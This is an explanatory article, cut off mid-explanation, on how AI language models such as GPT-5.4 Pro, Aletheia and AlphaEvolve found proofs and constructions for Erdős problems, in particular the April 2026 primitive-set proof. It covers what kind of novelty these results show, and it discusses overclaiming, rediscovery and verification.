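# AI models and new strategies in mathematics: Nature's May 2026 report and what followed

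## What Nature reported in May 2026

On 21 May 2026, *Nature* published Davide Castelvecchi's feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (volume 653, pages 664–665). Castelvecchi (2026) reported that large language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce text, had begun to find proofs using approaches that surprised specialists. The feature's title on the journal's website, *‘It is incredible’: How AI is transforming mathematics*, comes from a remark by one of the mathematicians Castelvecchi quoted.

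One day before the feature appeared, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Castelvecchi's text does not mention it. As far as the text shows, the opinions in the feature are based on smaller successes from the preceding months, above all one proof from April.

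### Conjectures, proofs and language models

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe but nobody has proved. For more than 350 years the most famous one was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number larger than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

A proof is an argument that settles a statement for every case at once. For example, to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, Euclid multiplied together the primes in an arbitrary finite list and added 1. The new number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list, and no finite list can be complete. The proof's strategy is its main idea, which here is to multiply the primes and add 1. Almost all of the difficulty is in thinking of that,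 and the rest is routine.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 does not always give a prime number. It does for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Mathematicians work in subfields, each with its own specialists and tools. Two examples are number theory, the study of whole numbers, and discrete geometry, the study of how points and lines can be arranged. An expert in one may know little of the other's methods, so a link between two subfields can go unnoticed for decades.

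The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind more than a thousand questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists and numbers them on a public website, and "Erdős problem" now means an entry on that list. Number 1196, the one in the *Nature* feature, is about "primitive" sets, in which no number divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} is not, because 3 divides 6. Erdős and two colleagues asked how large a certain sum over such a set can be when all its members are large.

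Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described Erdős problems as ranging from minor curiosities to central open questions, so the fact that an AI has solved one does not show that the result is important. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 1,221 of them on 17 October 2026. People or machines had resolved 576, including 139 by disproof. On 1 September, the research group Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had introduced a test made of 68 significant problems that Bloom picked from those still open in August.

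GPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known large language models. A user can type in a problem and get back several pages of argument, which may or may not be correct. Castelvecchi stressed that many of the recent advances came from such general-purpose models, with no special mathematical training. A model writes out intermediate text, called its chain of thought, as it works, but the company often shows users only a summary. The summary for #1196 is public, and a commenter on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* noticed that halfway through it the model dropped the approach that eventually worked and at one point looked for counterexamples instead.

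Lean is a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A complete Lean proof can be as short as `example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`. The part before `:=` is the claim, and `rfl` makes the checker compute both sides and compare them. Real proofs run to hundreds or thousands of lines. Willems points out that stating a problem in Lean is different from checking a solution to it. Problem #1196 has a checked solution, which Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, produced with software from the start-up Math, Inc.

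### The claims in the feature

Castelvecchi begins with Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not been to university. In April, at home in southwest England, Price used ChatGPT to solve #1196. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price, who was 23 and subscribed to the strongest version of ChatGPT, sent the model, GPT-5.4 Pro, a single prompt. "I didn't know what the problem was," Price said. The answer looked right, so Price forwarded it to Barreto, an occasional collaborator, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts.

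Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried and failed to prove the same conjecture, called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to sift through it and understand it. He and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the argument. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that Castelvecchi cites, attributes the initial proof to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro, meaning that people supplied the problem but no mathematical ideas. Price and Lichtman are among the paper's eight authors.

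The proof was newsworthy for its strategy. Lichtman compared it to an AI finding a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Castelvecchi explains that earlier attempts had begun by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability theory, whereas GPT kept the original formulation. Tao added that the solution nevertheless implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. The account of the earlier attempts is second-hand, since Castelvecchi credits it to "several commenters on various platforms", and it changed as other outlets repeated it. A week later, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) attributed the probabilistic framing to Erdős himself and changed Price's location to the United States.

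Generalizing from this case, Castelvecchi writes that the systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the existing literature, including in some of the other Erdős solutions that Price and Barreto had obtained. But in cases such as #1196, mathematicians had started to see glimpses of original "thought" (the quotation marks are Castelvecchi's), with the models making "surprising connections between subfields". The plural "cases" is harder to support from the feature, because #1196 is the only example of original thinking it describes.

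The quote "It is incredible" in the online title comes from Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI. He recalled that a year earlier people had suspected "some fundamental obstruction" would keep language models from ever going beyond their training data. The suspicion was reasonable, because a model learns by imitating existing text, and it isn't obvious how imitation could lead to an idea that the text lacks. Castelvecchi reports that Bubeck and others now thought it was only a matter of time before AI, working autonomously, matched the greatest mathematicians.

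Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, called the #1196 result "reasonably interesting", which Litt would not say of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, and criticised the hype around AI results in general. But Litt thought the sceptics were wrong about the models' future potential. The models know far more mathematics than any person, reason well and never get tired or discouraged, so Litt found it puzzling that they were not already making big discoveries. One possible explanation is that human mathematicians have some "secret sauce" that the models lack, but Litt considered that an open question: "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math."

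According to New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026), Litt made a bet with a colleague in March 2025, giving only a 25 per cent chance that an AI could write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. A year later Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet."

In the feature, Thang Luong, who leads the Superhuman Reasoning team at Google DeepMind, expressed the hope that "perhaps by 2030" AI and mathematicians would jointly win the Fields Medal. The International Mathematical Union gives the medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, every four years to mathematicians under 40. Luong attached no probability to the joint win, but the hope is easy to misread as a prediction, partly because Castelvecchi placed it directly after the sentence about AI matching the greatest mathematicians. The next medals are due in 2030, four years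 after the 2026 medals, which the Union announced on 23 July (Duong and Sumner, 2026, *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians*).

### Who was speaking

Bubeck and Luong work for companies that build the models, as does Mark Sellke, another OpenAI mathematician in the feature. *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'* (Lam, 2025) reports that Luong led the development of Google's reasoning system Deep Think. Litt and Tao work at universities, as do three others Castelvecchi quotes: Lauren Williams (Harvard), Jeremy Avigad (Carnegie Mellon) and Javier Gómez-Serrano (Brown).

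The two groups overlap more than their job titles suggest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described how Tao and Gómez-Serrano spent months in 2025 working with two Google DeepMind mathematicians on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini to write and improve programs for mathematical problems. Boris Alexeev, the first-named author of the paper on #1196, is at OpenAI. Price's subscription was a gift from an AI researcher, who also gave one to Barreto.

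Opinions in the feature don't divide neatly by employer either. Sellke expected humans to go on choosing the problems for a while. Gómez-Serrano, who works at a university, would not guess what things will be like in five years. Williams and Avigad spoke mostly about errors and about whether people would still understand the results. Employment matters most for the broad claims, that the supposed obstruction has gone and that AI will in time equal the greatest mathematicians, because Bubeck, the only person Castelvecchi names in support of them, has a commercial interest in whether they are true. The narrower claim, that the strategy for #1196 surprised specialists, is better supported. Lichtman, who praised the proof, had tried to solve the problem and failed.

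### Three meanings of "novel strategy"

Much of the disagreement about originality comes from people using the word "new" for different things.

A strategy is new to the problem if specialists in the subfield use it routinely but nobody has tried it on that question. Many AI solutions of Erdős problems before April 2026 were new in this sense at most. Physics World describes them as applications of standard techniques, and Scientific American noted that many were less original than they first appeared.

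A strategy can be new to a subfield even though mathematicians elsewhere already know it. The proof of #1196 used a strategy of this kind. Tao told Scientific American that the model had used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics that no one had thought to apply to this type of question. Alexeev and colleagues write that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since a 1935 paper by Erdős that founded this line of work. But in a blog post with the same title as the paper, Tao (2026) remarks that, in retrospect, many of the older arguments had implicitly relied on a closely related method. Alexeev and colleagues also treat their arguments as generalisations of one that David Lubell published in 1966 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

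Finally, a strategy can be new to all of mathematics. A common example is the tools Wiles developed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the start-up Axiom, told Physics World in May 2026 that "theory building is completely out of reach right now". He thought a model could find a surprising relation, but that the theoretical breakthrough still depended on a mathematician.

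The two halves of Castelvecchi's claim are consistent once these meanings are separated. A model can reuse a known technique and still make a surprising connection by applying it in a subfield where nobody had used it. The same distinction applies to the geometry result that OpenAI announced on 20 May. The company emphasised that its model had brought unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory into an elementary geometric question, while a columnist for the Mathematical Association of America wrote in *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* that the model had of course worked with ideas mathematicians already had. Both can be right if the strategy was new to the subfield but already known elsewhere in mathematics.

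Bubeck's "fundamental obstruction" can also mean either that a model can only repeat arguments it has read, or that it can only combine ideas already in its training data. A proof like that of #1196 is strong evidence against the first claim, since the experts knew of no such argument. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because the formula and Lubell's argument were both in print long before.

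The three kinds of novelty also require different checks. Reading the papers about a problem may be enough to confirm that a strategy is new to that problem. Confirming that it is new to a subfield takes people like Lichtman, who know the literature well enough to recognize an unfamiliar strategy. Nobody knows all of mathematics, so a claim that a strategy has no precedent anywhere is always provisional.

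## From literature search to first results, 2025 to March 2026

### The argument that models only recombine

The case for the "fundamental obstruction" that Bubeck remembered is that models learn by imitation, so they should be very unlikely to output an argument unlike anything in their training text. A proof that looks new may already have been published where few people look, or the model may have combined pieces of several published proofs. Outsiders can rarely rule out either explanation because they usually cannot search the training data. On this view, a model might become a superb assistant and still never produce the kind of idea that leads to a new area of research, because nothing in its training favours a concept that no text contains.

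The word "recombine" makes the argument hard to test. People also build proofs from known parts, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs only multiplication, addition and division. If every such proof counts as recombination, no proof could count against the argument. It is testable only if it is about something specific that models cannot do. If the claim is that models only repeat their training data, a correct proof of a statement missing from that data refutes it. If the claim is that they combine only ideas that are already close together in the literature, a proof using a technique from a distant subfield that the problem's specialists had overlooked would count against it. If the claim is that they can never go beyond existing concepts, only a new concept that mathematicians then adopt would refute it.

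*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of the claim about repetition. Bubeck ran it on 20 August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, using a recent paper on gradient descent, the standard method for finding the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function by taking repeated steps downhill. The step size is η, and *L* measures how quickly the slope can change. The paper examined when the drops in the function's value shrink steadily, so that no step lowers the function by more than the step before. Its first version proved that this happens whenever η is at most 1/*L*, and showed that it can fail once η exceeds 1.75/*L*. A second version proved the result up to 1.75/*L*. Bubeck gave the model only the first version and asked for a better bound. After about 17 minutes it returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/*L*.

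Write *Dₖ* for the drop at step *k*, and Δ*ₖ* for the change in slope over that step. The model's proof combines three standard inequalities to get

*Dₖ* − *Dₖ₊₁* ≥ (3/(2*L*) − η) · ‖Δ*ₖ*‖²,

and the right-hand side cannot be negative when η ≤ 3/(2*L*).

Bubeck said the question was too new to be in the training data and found no web searches in the model's reasoning, and the model's proof differs from the one in the second version, so the model did more than repeat existing work. But Bubeck thought most experts would have needed only a few days to get as far, and the human proof of the full result relies on a clever weighting of inequalities that the model did not find. This was also a single experiment, run and graded by an employee of the company that makes the model.

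### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

Two months later OpenAI gave the sceptics their best example, which began with a real success. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, and Mark Sellke of OpenAI had used GPT-5 to look for published solutions to problems on Bloom's list. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke announced that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

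Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Fortune). GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, which the website listed as "open" only because Bloom personally knew of no solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

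The columnist Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That is a fair criticism of Weil's claim, but it understates the value of the search. A paper that settles an Erdős problem may never mention Erdős and may use the vocabulary of another subfield, so a keyword search will miss it. Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic" at finding connections that Google Scholar cannot. Bloom also thought the literature search was impressive without the exaggeration. This ability matters for original work too, because a model that can recognise an old theorem under a different description has part of what it needs to apply that theorem somewhere new.

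Even people trying to avoid this confusion soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto and Price, the pair later involved in #1196, used GPT-5.2 on #333 in December. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted the proof and said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and that no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto called it "quite gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

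A more thorough literature search may reveal that a result is a rediscovery, but no search can prove that it is new. When the result comes from a model, the model may also have reproduced the argument from its training data instead of finding it. Google DeepMind's mathematicians call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Reading the chain of thought can show that the model did not copy a proof from a web page, but it can't rule out that the proof, or a paraphrase of it, was in the training data.

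### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Isolated announcements give little evidence of how often a model succeeds, because failures mostly aren't made public. Google DeepMind made the first systematic attempt on Bloom's list, reported in two papers with overlapping teams. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, Aletheia, and *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running it on Erdős problems.

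Aletheia has three parts built on Gemini Deep Think: a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that looks for errors, and a reviser that fixes them. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the solution or the system reaches a set number of attempts. The system works in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean. The team had noticed that a model often finds flaws in a finished answer that it missed while writing, possibly because a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

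Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these answers and reached a definite verdict on 200.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems in the sweep | 700 |
| Answers with a definite human verdict | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
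| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Of those 13, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of those 13, apparently new in whole or in part | 4 |

Four out of 700 is a success rate of about 0.6 per cent. The verifier had approved all 137 flawed answers, so it was a coarse filter. In the 50 misreadings, the model tended to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way was easiest to answer, even where an expert would have seen at once that Erdős meant something else.

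Aletheia seems to have proved four of the nine known results independently, and it found the published solutions to the other five. One of the rediscoveries, #397, is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A 1981 paper had settled another, #1089, in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that they had answered Erdős's question.

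The count of new results fell after publication. On 5 February 2026 Feng and colleagues reclassified #935 as a rediscovery, which left five, and the March version of the paper on Aletheia lists four. The team calls its classification an upper bound on novelty. It attributes the many rediscoveries to problems that had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, with solutions so simple that they would have drawn little attention had a person found them.

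### A known theorem that nobody had applied

Problem #652, one of the four, concerns *n* points in the plane, sorted by how many different distances each has to the others, with the fewest first. For each *k*, let α*ₖ* be the smallest number such that, for all large *n*, some arrangement keeps the number of distances at the *k*-th point below about α*ₖ*√*n*. Erdős asked whether α*ₖ* must grow without limit as *k* increases, which would mean that only a limited number of points can have unusually few distances at once.

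Aletheia's proof takes the first *k* points as centres and draws a circle around each centre for every distance from it to another point. Each centre has fewer than α*ₖ*√*n* distances, so there are fewer than *k*α*ₖ*√*n* circles. Each of the remaining *n* − *k* points lies on exactly one circle around each centre, so it lies on *k* circles. There are therefore at least (*n* − *k*)*k* pairs of a point and a circle through it.

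János Pach and Micha Sharir had proved a limit on such pairs in 1998. For *n* points and *N* circles, there can be at most a constant times

*n*^(3/5) · *N*^(4/5) + *n* + *N*.

Putting in the bound on the number of circles turns the first term into *n* · (*k*α*ₖ*)^(4/5). After dividing both counts by *n* and letting *n* grow, what remains is

*k* ≤ *C* · ((*k*α*ₖ*)^(4/5) + 1)

for some constant *C*. This forces α*ₖ* to grow at least as fast as a constant times *k*^(1/4), so the answer to Erdős's question is yes.

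The theorem supplies nearly all of the proof. Aletheia added the observation that the question is about points on circles, after which the calculation takes a few lines. In the terms used earlier, the strategy was new only to this problem. GPT-5.2 Pro solved #652 at about the same time by a similar route, using a theorem from 2021.

The raw output also needed correction. It cited a theorem from a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir that the team could not find, and gave both exponents as 2/3, which is correct for straight lines. With those exponents, the same steps would make α*ₖ* grow like √*k*, faster than the real theorem can show. The bound was false, but the conclusion still held because either rate goes to infinity.

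Feng and colleagues rate their results on a scale from 0, for a suitable student exercise, to 4, for a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. They put #652 at level 0, along with #654 and #1040, which Aletheia partly answered. The remaining new result, #1051, shows that a certain infinite sum is always irrational, and they put it at level 1. They think Aletheia succeeded through clever technical manipulation or wide knowledge rather than what mathematicians would call real creativity, though they admit that "creativity" is subjective.

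One result outside the Erdős list fits that description less well. Tony Feng, a leader of the project, and two colleagues had been studying "eigenweights", constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. They could calculate some examples but had no general method. Asked about three families in turn, Aletheia computed the eigenweights for each with tools from algebraic combinatorics that the three researchers did not know. A strategy therefore crossed between subfields, with people supplying only the questions, months before the proof of #1196. However, the tools were already established, and the judgement that they were unfamiliar comes from the people who ran the system.

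### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

The argument from imitation applies only partly to AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and a colleague (2025) used it to look for constructions, such as tight packings of shapes, rather than proofs. The system keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, separate code scores the new versions, and the high scorers become the starting point for the next round. The model's suggestions may depend heavily on its training data, but they are selected by score, and over many rounds the programs can become very different from anything in that data.

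In "search mode", each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an object better than the best found so far. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates with little computation. In "generalizer mode", the system is asked to write a program that works for every size of a problem, in the hope that it will spot a pattern in small cases.

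The 67 problems included solved and unsolved ones. Quanta Magazine reported that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months, but the team, which lacked expertise in many of the fields, needed only a day or two for each.

Some improvements were small, as with Kakeya sets. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, where counting starts again from 0 after *p* − 1, three-dimensional space has only *p*³ points. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For primes one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified error of order *p*. In four dimensions, the new construction agreed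 almost everywhere with a published one. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it may have been in the underlying model's training data, a concern that also arose with #397.

People also gave the systems information beyond the questions themselves. In a related problem, on Nikodym sets in a plane of *q*² points, the aim is again to find a small set, so leaving out more points is better. AlphaEvolve at first left out only about *q* log *q* points. When the team told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it soon came close and eventually found several constructions that did so. Barreto and Price similarly found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved. Knowing that an answer exists is a useful hint that someone working on an open problem doesn't have.

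Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels where nobody has yet spent the time to find "the right combination of standard ideas", but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. Sceptics describe what models do in similar terms, but Georgiev and colleagues considered it useful.

A later experiment is harder to classify because AlphaEvolve produced the examples but people had to recognize what was in them. In October 2025 five mathematicians had AlphaEvolve look for pairs of permutations with a large value of a quantity called the *d*-invariant. It produced about 50 lines of code. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of objects being permuted was a power of 2. Studying those cases, the group found enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for, in a structure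 that specialists had known for 50 years.

### Opinion in early 2026

By late March 2026, AI had helped solve around 50 Erdős problems, according to Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026). Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro in January to solve one of them, #728, a question about divisibility. Nobody found an earlier solution, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, checked the proof in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) nonetheless describes the problem as minor and the methods as known. Models from three companies had also solved a problem about hypergraphs, a generalisation of networks, from Epoch AI's collection of open research questions.

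Most mathematicians who spoke publicly had come to accept that the models were useful, but they disagreed about how useful they would become. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the models were "now useful research assistants", and that colleagues who had tried only older ones did not appreciate the change. The magazine still judged AI "nowhere near" solving major open problems. Tao compared the models to jumping robots that can sometimes clear a six-foot wall no human could climb, but cannot plan a route up a mountain. Pak doubted that AI would make any progress on the hardest questions of number theory. Litt said he would be shocked if, within 20 years, AI were not producing better mathematics than every human by many measures.

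Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, was unsure who deserved credit for an idea in one of his own results. He and his colleagues had asked a system built on Gemini to prove a simple case of a theorem in algebraic geometry, and the proof was so clear that they could see from it how the general argument should go. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?"

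## The April 2026 proof about primitive sets

### The question

In a primitive set, no member divides another. The primes form one, and so do the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on), because multiplying one of them by a whole number above 1 adds at least a third factor. The same is true for any other fixed number of prime factors. Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student’s Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* (2022) points out that the numbers from 501 to 1,000 are also a primitive set, since doubling any of them gives a number above 1,000. That set contains half of the numbers up to 1,000, whereas primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

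Because primitive sets vary so much, counting their members isn't very informative. Erdős instead gave each number *n* the weight 1/(*n* log *n*), where log is the natural logarithm, and added up the weights. The total for {2, 3, 55} is about 0.721 + 0.303 + 0.005 = 1.029. The total for the 500 numbers from 501 to 1,000 is only about 0.106, because large numbers have tiny weights. Mathematicians call the total of a set *A*'s weights its Erdős sum and write it *f*(*A*).

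If *A* contains every whole number from 2 up to *x*, the sum grows without limit as *x* increases, though extremely slowly, at about the rate of log log *x*. In 1935 Erdős proved that the sums for all primitive sets, including infinite ones, stay below a single fixed number.

Erdős conjectured that the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set, about 1.6366. This is problem #164 on Bloom's list, and Lichtman proved it in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (2022).

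Problem #1196 is about primitive sets whose members are all large. The primes do badly here, because the primes above *x* have a sum of only about 1/log *x*, which goes to zero. The numbers with exactly *k* prime factors do better. They are all at least 2*ᵏ*, so they are large when *k* is large, and their sum approaches 1 as *k* grows. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that in the long run no primitive set does better than that:

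if *A* is primitive and all its members are at least *x*, then *f*(*A*) ≤ 1 + *o*(1).

Here *o*(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Alexeev and colleagues date the conjecture to 1966, while Lichtman's paper gives 1968. In the blog post announcing the work of Alexeev and colleagues, Tao called the conjecture one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets.

### The earlier bound of 1.399

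Before April 2026, the best result on #1196 was Lichtman's, with about 1.399 in place of 1. It developed from Erdős's 1935 argument, which Lichtman and Pomerance had sharpened in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (2018).

For each member *a* of the set, the argument defines *Lₐ* as the collection of multiples *ab* for which every prime factor of *b* is at least as large as the largest prime factor of *a*. For the set {2, 3, 55}, *L₂* contains all the even numbers, *L₃* contains the odd multiples of 3, and *L₅₅* contains the multiples 55*b* for which *b* has no prime factor below 11.

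These collections never overlap. If the prime factors of any number *N* are listed from smallest to largest, *N* belongs to *Lₐ* exactly when *a* is the product of the first few primes on the list. Lichtman compares this to the way a dictionary orders words by their first letters. If *N* belonged to the collections of two different members, both members would be products of primes from the start of the same list. The one with fewer primes would then divide the other, which can't happen in a primitive set.

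Since the collections don't overlap, their shares of the whole numbers add up to at most 1. In the example the shares are 1/2, 1/6 and about 0.004. A 19th-century theorem of Franz Mertens gives the share of *Lₐ* in general as roughly

1 / (*e*^γ · *a* log *P*(*a*)),

where *P*(*a*) is the largest prime factor of *a*, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, so that *e*^γ is about 1.781. The weight in the Erdős sum has log *a* where this formula has log *P*(*a*). As *P*(*a*) is never larger than *a*, the weight of *a* is at most about 1.781 times its share. Adding over the whole set gives *f*(*A*) ≤ 1.781, apart from some care with small numbers.

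The argument greatly overestimates the weight of numbers without a large prime factor. For 1,024, which is 2¹⁰, it replaces log 1,024 with log 2 and so overestimates the weight by a factor of ten. The estimate is almost exact when the largest prime factor, *P*(*a*), is nearly as large as *a*. To improve the bound, Lichtman therefore had to show that a primitive set cannot contain too many numbers with such a large prime factor.

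He did this by also using the second largest prime factor. Suppose that *a* is less than *P*(*a*)^(1+*v*) for every member *a*, where *v* is between 0 and 1. Lichtman showed that many further collections, belonging to certain multiples of the members, don't overlap either. They take up so much room that the original collections have a combined share of at most about √*v*. Numbers with a larger *v* use up more of the share, but the argument also overestimates their weights by a factor of 1 + *v*. In the worst possible mixture, the bound falls by a factor of

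∫₀¹ d*v* / (2√*v* (1 + *v*)) = π/4,

and 1.781 × π/4 is about 1.399.

The same paper shows why the largest prime factor alone could never be enough. The argument for 1.781 works for any set whose collections don't overlap, including some sets that aren't primitive. Lichtman showed that 1.781 is essentially the true maximum for that wider class.

Lichtman planned to bring in the third largest prime factor, then the fourth, and so on. In a comment on Bloom's page for #1196, he wrote that using *k* prime factors led to a complicated optimisation problem with a *k*-dimensional integral. He had periodically asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results for small *k*.

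### One prompt and 80 minutes

Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on 13 April 2026. A reader copied his prompt from the shared chat into pr337h4m's discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of its ability to craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. After stating the problem, he reminded the model that the argument might need creative and novel elements. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, it took about 30 more minutes to write up the solution as a paper.

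The prompt contained no mathematics apart from the problem. It encouraged the model to try something unusual and didn't mention that the problem was unsolved. Price and Barreto had found that mentioning this discouraged an earlier model. The ban on searching kept the model from looking up Lichtman's papers during the run, though they may have been in its training data.

Lichtman's comparison with an overlooked chess opening referred to how the proof begins. Tao similarly told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". He said that everyone had started with the same standard sequence of moves, and that the problem may have been easier than expected.

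The earlier bounds depend on the largest one or two prime factors of each number, while the new proof uses all of them. This difference is clear from the formulas, although mathematicians have disagreed about how best to describe the usual first step.

### Random chains of divisors

A small case, essentially Lubell's 1966 argument, illustrates the basic idea. A sequence starts at 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, and each step divides the current number by one of its prime factors, chosen at random, until the sequence reaches 1. The first step leads to 6, 10 or 15, each with probability 1/3. Every number in the sequence divides all the numbers before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the sequence reaches each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. They add up to exactly 1 for {6, 10, 15} and to 2/3 for {5, 6}.

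A random sequence like this, in which the next step depends only on the current position, is a Markov chain. Proving the conjecture this way requires a chain that hits each large number *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*). The Erdős sum of a primitive set of large numbers is then close to the probability that the chain hits the set, which is at most 1.

Tao explains in his post why this approach had to work in principle. For any choice of weights, if an upper bound holds for all primitive sets, some random way of choosing chains of divisors proves it, though the total "probability" may have to be a number other than 1. The hard part is finding a random chain whose probabilities can be calculated. Dividing by a prime factor chosen at random, with equal chances, doesn't give anything close to 1/(*n* log *n*).

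The model's solution used the von Mangoldt function, Λ, a standard tool for studying primes. Λ(*q*) is log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. For example, Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) are all log 2, and Λ(3) is log 3, but Λ(6) is 0 because 6 has two different prime factors.

The sum of Λ(*q*) over all the divisors *q* of *n* is log *n*, because numbers factor into primes in only one way. If *n* contains the prime *p* exactly *k* times, then the divisors *p*, *p*², ..., *pᵏ* contribute log *p* each, which makes log(*pᵏ*) in total. Adding these totals for all the primes in *n* gives log *n*. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12, and the divisors 1, 6 and 12 contribute nothing.

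It follows that the numbers Λ(*q*)/log *n* add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The von Mangoldt chain moves from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*, and it stops at 1. From 12 there are three possible first steps:

| Divide by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |

One complete chain is 12 → 4 → 2 → 1. The first step has probability 0.44. From 4, the chain goes to 2 or straight to 1 with probability 1/2 each, and from 2 it can only go to 1, so the whole chain has probability about 0.22. Another is 12 → 3 → 1, with probability 0.28, because the chain can only go from 3 to 1. The other three chains, 12 → 4 → 1, 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 and 12 → 6 → 2 → 1, together have the remaining probability of one half.

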